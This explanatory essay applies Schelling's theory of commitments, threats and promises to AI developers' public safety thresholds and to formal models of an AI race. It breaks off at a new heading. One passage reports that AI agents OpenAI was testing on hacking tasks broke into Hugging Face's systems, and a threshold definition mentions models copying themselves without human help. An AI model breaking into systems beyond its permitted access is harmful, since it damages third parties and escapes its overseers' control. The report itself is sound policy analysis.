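# Public safety thresholds at AI companies: when a pledge deters rivals and when it binds only the company that makes it

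## What did Schelling mean by a commitment, a threat and a promise?

A strategic commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own later options, so that others can count on what one will do. The American economist Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 Nobel memorial prize in economics, set out the theory of these commitments in the 1950s and 1960s. He drew his examples from house sales, wage talks, kidnappings and the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. The theory applies to any public pledge meant to influence others, so it bears on the safety thresholds at which AI developers say they will add safeguards, delay or stop.

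### Gaining by giving up options

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, started from a difficulty in ordinary haggling. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale. Both know this, so each expects the other to give way rather than lose the deal, and no price is a natural stopping point. The buyer can claim that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would in fact pay more.

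Schelling's remedy was for the buyer to make the claim true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party. The buyer forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any price above $16,000 would then cost the buyer more in total than the house is worth to them. At $17,000, for example, the total would be $22,000. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet strengthens the buyer's position only by making some of the buyer's own choices worse.

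Wage talks are a more realistic example of why, as Schelling put it, a negotiator's "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that the firm can easily pay $2, and even that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less. This puts the officials' own posts at risk, so they could not accept $1.60 even if they wanted to. A government whose legislature has fixed its position by law, and will not meet again in time to change it, has a similar advantage over one that can agree to anything.

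The military example of a commitment is the burned bridge. An army with a bridge behind it may retreat if the enemy keeps advancing, and an enemy who knows this may keep advancing. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that once the bridge is burned, the enemy has to decide what to do about opponents who can only stand and fight. He described this with a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance". Before a collision, there is often a period when only one driver can still prevent it. Someone who makes a successful commitment gives up that chance and leaves it to the other side, who must then turn aside to avoid the collision.

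Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, reduced all these manoeuvres to a single operation. Players visibly and irreversibly lower some of their own payoffs, so that the course they have committed to becomes the one they would choose anyway. A bet does this by attaching a fine for backing out, and burning a bridge does it by removing an option altogether. When moving first is an advantage, an unconditional commitment of this kind is as good as the first move, because the other side must respond to a settled choice.

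### Threats, warnings and promises

An unconditional commitment fixes what a party will do, whatever the other side does. In a threat, a party declares that if the other side does a certain thing, it will respond in a way that hurts them, even though it would clearly rather not when the time comes. A threat is therefore useful only if the other side moves first or can be made to declare its move first.

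A threat differs from a warning in that the speaker would be reluctant to carry it out. Schelling proposed the word "warning" for a statement of what the speaker would do in any case, such as a householder telling a trespasser that she will call the police. If she says she will shoot, she is making a threat, since she would probably not want to do it when the time came. A warning needs no commitment because the speaker already has an interest in doing what she says, though she may need evidence to show this. A warning that works usually leaves both sides better off, since it prevents something neither of them wanted.

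A promise is a commitment to respond in a way that benefits the other side, even though the one who makes it may later be tempted not to follow through. Schelling illustrated its value with a legal privilege of corporations, the right to be sued. A firm that no one could sue could not borrow money or sign a contract, because no one could hold it to the agreement afterwards. In another of his examples, a kidnapper would like to let a hostage go, and the hostage would gladly swear never to identify him, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding. Schelling suggested that the hostage might confess to a shameful secret, or commit a shameful act in the kidnapper's presence, which the kidnapper could reveal if the hostage broke the oath.

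The recipient of a promise can release the speaker from it, as a lender can forgive a debt. A threat or an unconditional commitment works only if the other side lacks that power, because it would use it at once.

In practice, threats and promises often come together because a threat alone can fail. In one of the small games in *The Strategy of Conflict*, the column player would get 5 from her preferred move if there were no threat. A threat cuts that to 1, but the move her opponent wants would leave her with 0, so she ignores the threat. She gives way only when her opponent also promises to treat her well if she complies, which raises the 0 to 4. Similarly, spies won't come forward under the threat of relentless pursuit unless the government also offers immunity. Schelling concluded that threat and promise are probably best seen as two aspects of one tactic, and he admitted that he could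 not draw an exact line between them.

Threats and promises still differ in when their maker has to carry them out. A threat that works is never carried out, so its maker gives up little, and making it larger than necessary wastes nothing as long as the other side still believes it. If the threat fails, its maker must either go through with it or be seen not to. A promise has to be kept when it succeeds, because the other side has done what was asked and expects the reward, so any excess in the offer is wasted.

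### An entrant, an incumbent and a bond

In a standard example from economics, one firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and a second firm, the entrant, decides whether to come in. If it does, the incumbent can fight it with ruinously low prices or accommodate it by sharing the market.

| What happens | Incumbent | Entrant | Incumbent, with a bond of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 10 | 0 | 10 |
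| Entrant comes in, incumbent fights | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent accommodates | 5 | 4 | −2 |

The incumbent wants to keep its 10, so it announces that it will fight any newcomer. If the entrant believed this, it would stay out, since 0 is better than −2. But the entrant can see that once it has come in, the incumbent will choose between −1 from fighting and 5 from accommodating, and will accommodate. The announcement is therefore not credible, and the entrant comes in and gets 4.

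Now suppose the incumbent deposits a bond of 7 with a third party and forfeits it if it ever accommodates. Accommodation is then worth 5 minus 7, or −2, which is worse than the −1 from fighting. The entrant therefore expects a fight and stays out, and the incumbent keeps its 10 and gets the bond back. Any bond above 6 would work, because the incumbent gains 6 by accommodating instead of fighting. A bond of 5 would be worse than none, because accommodation would still be worth 0 against −1 for fighting, so the entrant would come in anyway and the incumbent would lose the 5. Schelling made the same point about penalties that are too small, which leave behaviour unchanged and simply become a loss.

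Fighting leaves each firm exactly 6 worse off than accommodation, so the threat does not depend on hurting the entrant more than the incumbent. The game theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described threats as if they required this difference in harm, and Schelling spent several pages disagreeing. A threat's success depends on whether the threatened party believes it and prefers to avoid the threatened action.

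The German economist Reinhard Selten later turned this kind of looking ahead into a formal test, subgame perfection. An older test, due to John Nash, requires only that no player could do better by changing plans while the other player's plan stays the same. The empty threat passes Nash's test. If the incumbent plans to fight, the entrant does best to stay out, and if the entrant stays out, the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight, because it never has to. Selten's stricter test requires each player's plan to be the best available from every point the game could reach, including points that the plans themselves prevent. The plan "fight if someone enters" fails this test at the point just after entry, unless the bond is in place. A threat is credible when carrying it out would be in the speaker's interest once the occasion arises, and a commitment is a way to ensure that it would be.

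Suppose the incumbent in the same market promised the entrant 4.5 to stay away. The entrant would accept, since entry is worth only 4, and the incumbent would keep 5.5, slightly more than the 5 it gets from sharing. The incumbent has to pay only if the promise works. If the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would owe nothing. The bond, by contrast, costs nothing if the entrant stays out, but if the entrant comes in, the incumbent has to fight and ends with −1 when it could have had 5. The promise also needs enforcing. Once the entrant has let its opportunity pass, the incumbent would rather keep the 4.5, and a court that will not uphold agreements in restraint of trade would not make it pay.

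### How commitments fail

A bond or a burned bridge can influence the other side only if they learn of it before they act. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post in a society where a signed oath is absolutely binding. Each signs a final offer before the other's letter arrives, the offers are incompatible, and they lose a sale they both wanted. In the entry game, an incumbent that posts its bond after the entrant has built its factory commits itself to a price war too late to deter entry.

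For a threat to work, the other side must also have evidence that it is real. A man on the telephone can say that he has a loaded gun, but he cannot show it. Schelling thought that China's threat failed in a similar way in the Korean War. In 1950 China tried to warn the United States that it would fight if American troops occupied the whole of North Korea, but the Americans missed the warning, misunderstood it or did not believe it. China then moved its armies in secretly. This gave it a great tactical surprise, but the armies could not deter the Americans, who did not know they were there.

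Whether a commitment is worth making depends partly on the risk that the message will not get through. Let *p* be the chance that the entrant comes in despite the bond, perhaps because it never heard of the bond. The incumbent's expected payoff is 10 × (1 − *p*) − *p* = 10 − 11*p* if it posts the bond, and a certain 5 if it posts no bond and shares the market. Posting the bond therefore has the higher expected payoff only if *p* is below 5/11, or about 45 per cent.

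For a threat to work, the other side must also still be able to choose differently. If it has already acted, or has bound itself to act, a threat can only guarantee the damage it was supposed to prevent. The target of a threat can therefore defend itself by committing first or by becoming visibly unable to comply. Schelling noticed that some trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock, so a robber would gain nothing by threatening the driver.

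Complying with a threat must also prevent the punishment. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that he will be safe if he stops. Schelling called this the assurance that every coercive threat needs, and he thought governments neglected it because they concentrated on describing the punishment. A country that expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike first. Xenophon, the Greek soldier and writer, seems to have understood both commitment and assurance. He placed his own troops with their backs to a ravine so that they could not retreat, and when he had to attack a hill he left its defenders a way to escape.

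Finally, the other side must see that nobody can easily undo the commitment, and many commitments that look firm are easy to undo. In the house sale, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The incumbent could likewise pay the holder of its bond to release it. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent is about to fight, and the holder, who collects only if the incumbent accommodates, will get nothing. If the holder releases the incumbent for a fee of 3, the incumbent can accommodate and end with 2 instead of −1, the holder gains 3, and the entrant gets its 4. All three gain from cancelling the bond, so an entrant who expects them to cancel it will not be deterred. Schelling suggested spreading such bets among so many people that buying them all out would be impracticable. He also imagined firms that would hold commitments as a business and whose success would depend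 on a reputation for never renegotiating.

Loose wording is another way out of a commitment. Once a threat has failed to deter, both sides want to avoid the punishment and will look for a reading of the original words that allows it. The threatened side can foresee this. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the programme of aid for rebuilding Europe, said that it would give more to countries with sound economic policies and less to the rest. But it had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything, and this made the announcement hard to take seriously. In Berlin, Western troops occupied the western sectors, and Schelling considered that commitment almost impossible to escape. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, and when the Wall went up the Western governments were able to decide that it did not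 oblige them to use force.

A clear line may still be easy to cross gradually. Schelling's example was a child who is told not to go in the water. He puts his feet in from the bank, stands up, wades a little and is soon swimming, without ever taking a step large enough to justify punishment. Schelling therefore advised against tying one large penalty to a critical point when the conduct grows gradually. A donor who threatens to end all aid if a government misuses too much of it will hesitate to carry out the threat, and the government knows that. Small cuts for small misuses are easier to believe, and making the first few shows that the donor will make the rest.

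Schelling thought a declaration binds its author only when going back on it would mean losing something, usually reputation. Political scientists now call such losses audience costs. For reputation to be at stake, other people must be able to see both the declaration and whether its author kept to it. Schelling also thought a commitment would be worthless from the start if a government could cancel it simply by announcing that it no longer held.

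### Deterrence and compellence

Most of the threats so far have been meant to deter, which means stopping someone from starting something by making them expect a worse outcome from acting than from holding back. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone do something or stop doing it.

Schelling explained the difference between deterring and compelling with two cars. If I park across your path, I have deterred you. I need do nothing more, and whether we collide is up to you. To make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can't stop and only I can prevent the crash, which is harder to arrange and more dangerous for you. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a threat meant to compel needs a deadline. Often the side making it also has to begin the punishment and keep it going until the other side acts, so it must be able to bear the punishment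 too.

Compellent demands are also less exact than deterrent ones. "Stay where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far, and the party giving way has to trust that a second demand will not follow the first. Giving way is also more humiliating than being deterred, because a deterred government can say it never intended to act, and no one can prove otherwise. In October 1962, the Soviet Union could not say it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. American warnings had failed to deter it from placing them there, so President Kennedy had to find a way to compel their removal. Schelling admired the naval blockade Kennedy chose because it recovered some of the advantages of deterrence. Once the American ships were in position, they could wait, and the Soviet captains had to decide whether to sail on.

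Trying to stop something already under way falls between deterrence and compellence, but Schelling placed it closer to compellence. The other side has to change course, someone has to set a deadline, and the pressure may have to begin before there is any result.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Some threats are too terrible to be believed. A government that threatens nuclear war over a minor border incident would almost certainly refuse to start one. It can make the threat smaller by threatening only a chance of war. In the entry game, suppose the incumbent could arrange that entry would lead to a fight with probability *q* and to accommodation otherwise. The entrant's expected payoff would be 4 × (1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 4 − 6*q*, which is below zero once *q* is more than two-thirds. A probability just above that is enough to keep the entrant out. If the entrant comes in anyway,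 the incumbent can expect about 1, compared with −1 from a certain fight.

The incumbent cannot get this result by saying that it *may* fight, because that leaves it free to choose, and an incumbent that is free to choose accommodates. Schelling argued that the uncertainty has to come from something outside the threatener's control. His example was a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will slow down once the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He does not need to convince the hitchhiker that he would deliberately kill them both, because at that speed they might crash whether he wants it or not.

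Schelling thought much of nuclear deterrence worked in this way. Perhaps neither superpower would ever choose all-out war over a local dispute, but every crisis put forces on alert, shortened the time for decisions and made an accident or a misreading more likely. A small war in Europe could deter by raising the chance of a large one that neither government had decided on. The side making the threat runs the same risk as the other side from the moment the threat begins, so the risk has to be low enough to tolerate until the other side complies. A crisis that ends without harm may still have been dangerous, just as a round of Russian roulette is dangerous even for a player who survives it.

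## What kind of commitment is an AI developer's safety threshold?

AI developers usually write their safety thresholds as if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay release or further training until certain safeguards are in place. A primer on the idea from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the example of a model that could advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer could release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and could keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

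The format suited people who disagreed about how soon such models would arrive, because it required little more than some tests until they did, and safeguards only then. METR, a nonprofit that builds tests for dangerous capabilities, has kept track of the policies that followed. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

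### The four parts of a pledge

An if-then commitment has to name a capability, a test for it, a safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in September 2023 plainly states all four (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic has since replaced it with a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026), but the original is a clear case of a developer binding itself almost regardless of what its rivals do.

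Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, and most of the pledge concerned level 3. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with having only search engines and textbooks. Anthropic meant a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks.

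A model also counted as level 3 if it could do these things only after extra work costing less than 1 per cent of what was spent on training it. Anthropic included this because someone who stole a model could cheaply remove its trained refusals. The level therefore depended on what a model could do, even if it normally refused.

Anthropic committed to testing for level 3 every three months, and also whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvements in method. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. If the danger begins at 60 units, the tests should give a warning at 10. A model that passes at just under 10 units has its next test at just under 40, which it fails while still short of 60, so training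 can continue safely while staff finish the evaluation. This works only if the developer knows how much effective compute makes a model dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence.

Some safeguards applied to training and storing a level 3 model, and others to using it. Before training one, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and even a state could not do so without significant expense. It also had to write a definition of level 4. Before anyone inside or outside the company used the model, leading experts had to try to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least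 many dozens of hours for each subject.

If a test gave a warning and the security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training. It could resume if closer study showed that the test had been too conservative, but only after writing new tests and amending the policy. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If a model had already passed the danger point, staff would lock down the weights at once and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to let customers keep the models they were already using.

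Hardly any of this depended on other developers. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic would ignore what other companies' language models could already do when judging how much danger its own model added. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to British government policy, describes the measures as ones "we are unilaterally adopting". The one exception was that Anthropic could loosen the restrictions, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

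The four parts set out what Anthropic will do, but not what it will lose if it does something else. Without a loss like the $5,000 that Schelling's house buyer forfeits for paying too much, the pledge is only a declaration.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has two thresholds in each of three areas. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was still applying in September 2026, defines them roughly as follows.

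| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known weapons, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
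| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

When a model reaches High, OpenAI must keep it under strong security during development and sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing it. At Critical, the safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be enough. A group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee.

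OpenAI first invoked the Critical threshold on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it also judged its new safeguards sufficient for release.

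Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need for that to happen. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has such levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. The April 2026 version added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some of these areas, for risks that are significant but less than severe.

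Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, to catch a model that might reach the level before its next full assessment. An alert leads to a closer study and a response plan. If the model has reached the level, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, safeguards on what users can do have to be adequate only before outside release, while security against theft also matters for further development. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the 2026 version raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

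OpenAI and Google DeepMind both put off deciding on some safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the safety-tracking website AI Lab Watch, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability. Google DeepMind may likewise choose some safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant capability level. A developer that chooses its safeguards then, and also judges whether they are good enough, has some control over how long it must pause.

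Both companies also make their commitments depend more on what rivals do than Anthropic did in 2023. OpenAI may lower its safeguards under certain conditions if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do, reasoning that releasing one more adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards.

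### Why a stopping rule is not a threat

The "if" in an if-then commitment usually refers to the developer's own model. The pledge's strategic effect depends on whether it is also conditional on what rivals do, and Anthropic's 2023 pledge barely was. In Schelling's terms, it was an unconditional commitment, or at least an attempt at one.

Anthropic's pledge to stop is not a threat to rivals, because it doesn't respond to anything they do and wouldn't hurt them. Anthropic would stop because of what its own model could do, whether or not a rival had done anything. Stopping would hurt Anthropic, while its rivals could win the customers who wanted the most capable model and use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

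OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of the burden, all of which fell on the company itself. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

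Schelling's army burned its bridge so that it could not retreat. A developer that binds itself to stop gives up its ability to advance, and its rivals can continue unopposed. The developer is like an incumbent in the entry game whose bond forces it to share the market. Such a bond would guarantee the entrant a payoff of 4, so the entrant would come in.

The pledge matters as a commitment when the evidence of danger is mixed, a rival is close behind and managers would be tempted to carry on. A developer that was certain its next model would cause a catastrophe would presumably stop out of self-interest. Announcing this in advance would be only a warning, since it would tell others what the developer would do anyway.

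An unconditional safety threshold resembles a promise in that rivals benefit from it. But a promise rewards the other side for doing something, and rivals benefit from an unconditional pledge whatever they do. A developer that pledged to keep its threshold only as long as its rivals kept theirs would be making a conditional pledge, which combines a promise with something close to a threat.

An unconditional pledge can still change what a rival does, because the rival's best choice may depend on what it expects the developer to do.

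### What a pledge to hold does in three games

Suppose two developers are approaching the same threshold and neither has the safeguards ready. Each can hold (stop until the safeguards are in place) or race (carry on without them). The table gives invented payoffs for three versions of this situation, with the developer's payoff first in each pair and its rival's second.

| Game | Both hold | Developer holds, rival races | Developer races, rival holds | Both race |
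|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Assurance game | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing yields 5 instead of 3 against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races. Without a pledge, both race and get 1. If the developer binds itself to hold back and the rival believes it, the rival still races, because it gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. The developer's payoff falls from 1 to 0, and the rival's rises from 1 to 5. The pledge fails to deter the rival even though it is fully credible, and it strengthens the rival's reason to race by raising the gain from racing from 1 to 2.

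In the assurance game, by contrast, each company does better if both hold than if it races ahead alone. This might be true if both companies took the danger seriously and thought a lead was not worth the risk. Each then wants to do whatever the other does. If both expect a race, they race and get 2 each, although each would prefer that both hold. A pledge can change this outcome if it makes the rival sure that the developer will hold. The rival then holds too, because it gets 4 from holding and only 3 from racing, and the developer also gets 4.

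In this game, a pledge can deter the rival from racing even if the rival only partly trusts it. Let *p* be the probability the rival gives to the developer's holding. Holding is then worth 4*p* to the rival, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The rival therefore does better by holding if the pledge raises *p* above two-thirds.

Announcing an intention to hold may not be enough to convince the rival. A developer that secretly planned to race would make the same announcement, because it gets 3 if the rival holds and only 2 if the rival races. The rival therefore has little reason to believe the announcement, so the developer has to bind itself even in a game where both sides want the same outcome. Binding itself is risky, because if the rival misses or doubts the pledge and races, the developer gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get from an ordinary race. If *e* is the chance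 of this, the pledge has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *e*), which is more than 2 only if *e* is below one-half.

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. In this game, both developers fare worst if both race, perhaps because two unsafe models would make a disaster very likely. Each would rather hold alone than have both race, but would most like to race while the other holds. If the developer pledges to hold, the rival can get 3 by holding or 4 by racing, so it races. The developer then gets 1, and the rival gets the better outcome because of the pledge.

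In chicken, a developer gains by committing to race. A rival that is sure the developer will race gets 1 by holding and 0 by racing, so it holds, and the developer gets 4. In Schelling's terms, the developer has left the other driver the last clear chance to avoid a crash. A pledge to hold has one advantage, which is that it prevents the crash. If neither side could commit and each raced half the time, which is the symmetric equilibrium for these payoffs, both would race in one case out of four and each would get 2 on average. A developer that pledges to hold accepts a certain 1 instead, in exchange for removing the one-in-four chance of a crash. A company that cared more about avoiding disaster than these payoffs allow might think this worthwhile.

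The three games give different results because they differ on whether the rival would rather hold alongside a developer that is holding or race ahead of it. Published frameworks do not establish which the rival prefers. Google DeepMind writes in its framework that some of its safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. This suggests that holding alone achieves little, but that is equally true in the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. A rival's statements are also weak evidence, because a rival that intends to race still gains if others believe it will hold. The two companies' payoffs may also differ. A developer with a large lead might be content to hold if the others do, while one far behind might see a chance to catch up.

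A pledge might also work by changing the rival's payoffs, if it leads someone else to penalize the rival for racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 2 brings the rival's payoff from racing against a holder below the 3 it gets from holding, so it holds. A penalty of 1.5 leaves the payoff from racing at 3.5, so the rival still races. In chicken, any penalty above 1 is enough. In the assurance game, with a penalty of 1, the confidence the rival needs before it will hold falls from two-thirds to one-third. An unconditional pledge does not impose these penalties itself, so they would have to come from other people who hear it.

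### Other audiences for a pledge

One of these audiences is the developer's own future management. People write a threshold before they have a valuable model that crosses it, and they may expect to be tempted to ignore it once they do. Anthropic's undertaking to plan its finances for a pause makes sense as a response to that temptation, because a company that cannot afford to stop is unlikely to stop. The effect on rivals is indirect. A developer that prepares early may have working safeguards when the capability arrives, and a rival that goes ahead without them can no longer tell regulators or customers that nobody knows how to build them.

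Staff are another audience for a threshold. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, argued that thresholds change how a company's leaders see safety and security work. Without a threshold, leaders tend to regard model development as central to the company and security as nice to have but unrelated. A threshold helps them see that weak security might someday delay their next model, so they hire more people to work on it. Painter, METR's policy director, has helped many companies write these policies, so he knows them well but also has a stake in the idea. He offered the effect on hiring as his own observation. If enough good researchers preferred to work under a pledge, a rival without one would have to pay more to recruit them or write its own.

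Regulators could deter rivals most directly, because a rule applies even to companies that have pledged nothing. The Carnegie Endowment's primer presents voluntary pledges partly as prototypes that companies can try out before governments turn them into law. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic hoped its policy would give policymakers "useful inspiration". Some legal requirements have followed. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit California's law on transparency in frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. But OpenAI noted that its voluntary framework goes beyond current law in places, and a rival that doesn't match those extra commitments faces no legal penalty.

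A legal threshold would also burden some rivals much more than others. Painter described a concern about companies that reach the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the proposed security standards might mean stopping all research and moving the whole team to security. A large developer that already meets the standards would lose little if they became law.

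Customers may take a pledge as an assurance of quality. Anthropic compared its policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. It also planned to contractually require companies that distribute its models to adopt the same or similar safety measures. If large customers came to expect such measures from every supplier, a developer that raced past a threshold would lose sales. Anthropic hoped that, if other leading developers adopted the same standard, there would be a "race to the top" in which developers competed to solve safety problems so they could keep building larger models. Until rivals adopt the standard, customers who mainly want the most capable model can respond to one company's pause by buying from another, which increases the rival's reward for racing.

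## What do models of an AI race predict when one developer slows down?

The effect of a pledge in the three small games above depended on invented payoffs. Formal models of an AI race instead derive the payoffs from assumptions about profit, danger and what rivals can see of each other.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. The danger grows with the hostility between teams and usually with their number. More surprisingly, it tends to grow when teams know more about capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind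 lowers its safety level to stay ahead.

Suppose two teams are racing, the leader is ahead by 0.2, both know this, and each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. In equilibrium the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because anything higher would let the other team overtake it by taking more risk. If the leader committed to complete safety, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.8. The risk of disaster would fall from 80 to about 20 per cent, but the leader would lose a race it would otherwise have won. But teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint themselves.

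### Two firms and a rising level of safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety level, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is above the safety level. When the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment. The hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, stays the same or increases as that firm gets further ahead of the safety level. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

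Until then, firm *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *A*ᵢ is its own capability, *A*ⱼ is its rival's, and α is larger than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that increases its capability by 0.1 earns about 22 per cent more. If only its rival makes that gain, the firm earns about 10 per cent less. If both make it, each earns about 11 per cent more, which is less than either would gain by advancing alone.

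Pacing here means advancing at speed *g*, the same speed as safety. A firm that paces avoids the hazard as long as its rival stays at or below the safety level, but its profits grow more slowly than in a race. If both firms slow from 1 to *g* together, each loses (1 − *g*)(α − β) in profit growth. A firm that slows alone loses more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before.

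Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem uses these two costs as cutoffs for the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a permanent race, starting from the safety level, worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. The equilibria meet Selten's test of credibility, and each firm's plan depends only on the current capabilities and safety level.

| Effective hazard | Result |
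|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps both firms pacing forever |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and permanent racing is not |

In the worked example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one-half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so the firms could either both pace or both race. With a discount rate of 3, two firms that start level with each other and with safety each get 0.400 per unit of initial profit flow by pacing together and 0.345 by racing together. Both prefer to pace together, but both will race if each expects the other to.

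Now suppose one firm is level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival, by 0.1. It slows to speed *g* and lets the rival catch up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too. It ends with 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start, because it gave up its lead for a short period of safety. If the rival slows once it has drawn level, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. A leader that could resume racing would therefore expect to gain from slowing down if it thought the chance that the rival would also slow was more than about 17 per cent.

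The outcome depends heavily on how dangerous the firms believe the race is. At a constant hazard of 0.3, each firm's payoff is 0.435 if both race and 0.400 if both pace, so neither wants to slow down, partly because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. At a constant hazard of 1.2, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

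Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because a firm that keeps in step with it gives up less growth. If *g* rises from one-half to three-quarters, both cutoffs halve, to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant hazard of 0.9 is then above both, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In the model, neither firm can speed up safety progress by spending more on research, because its rate doesn't depend on what the firms do.

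### Pacing under the threat of a race

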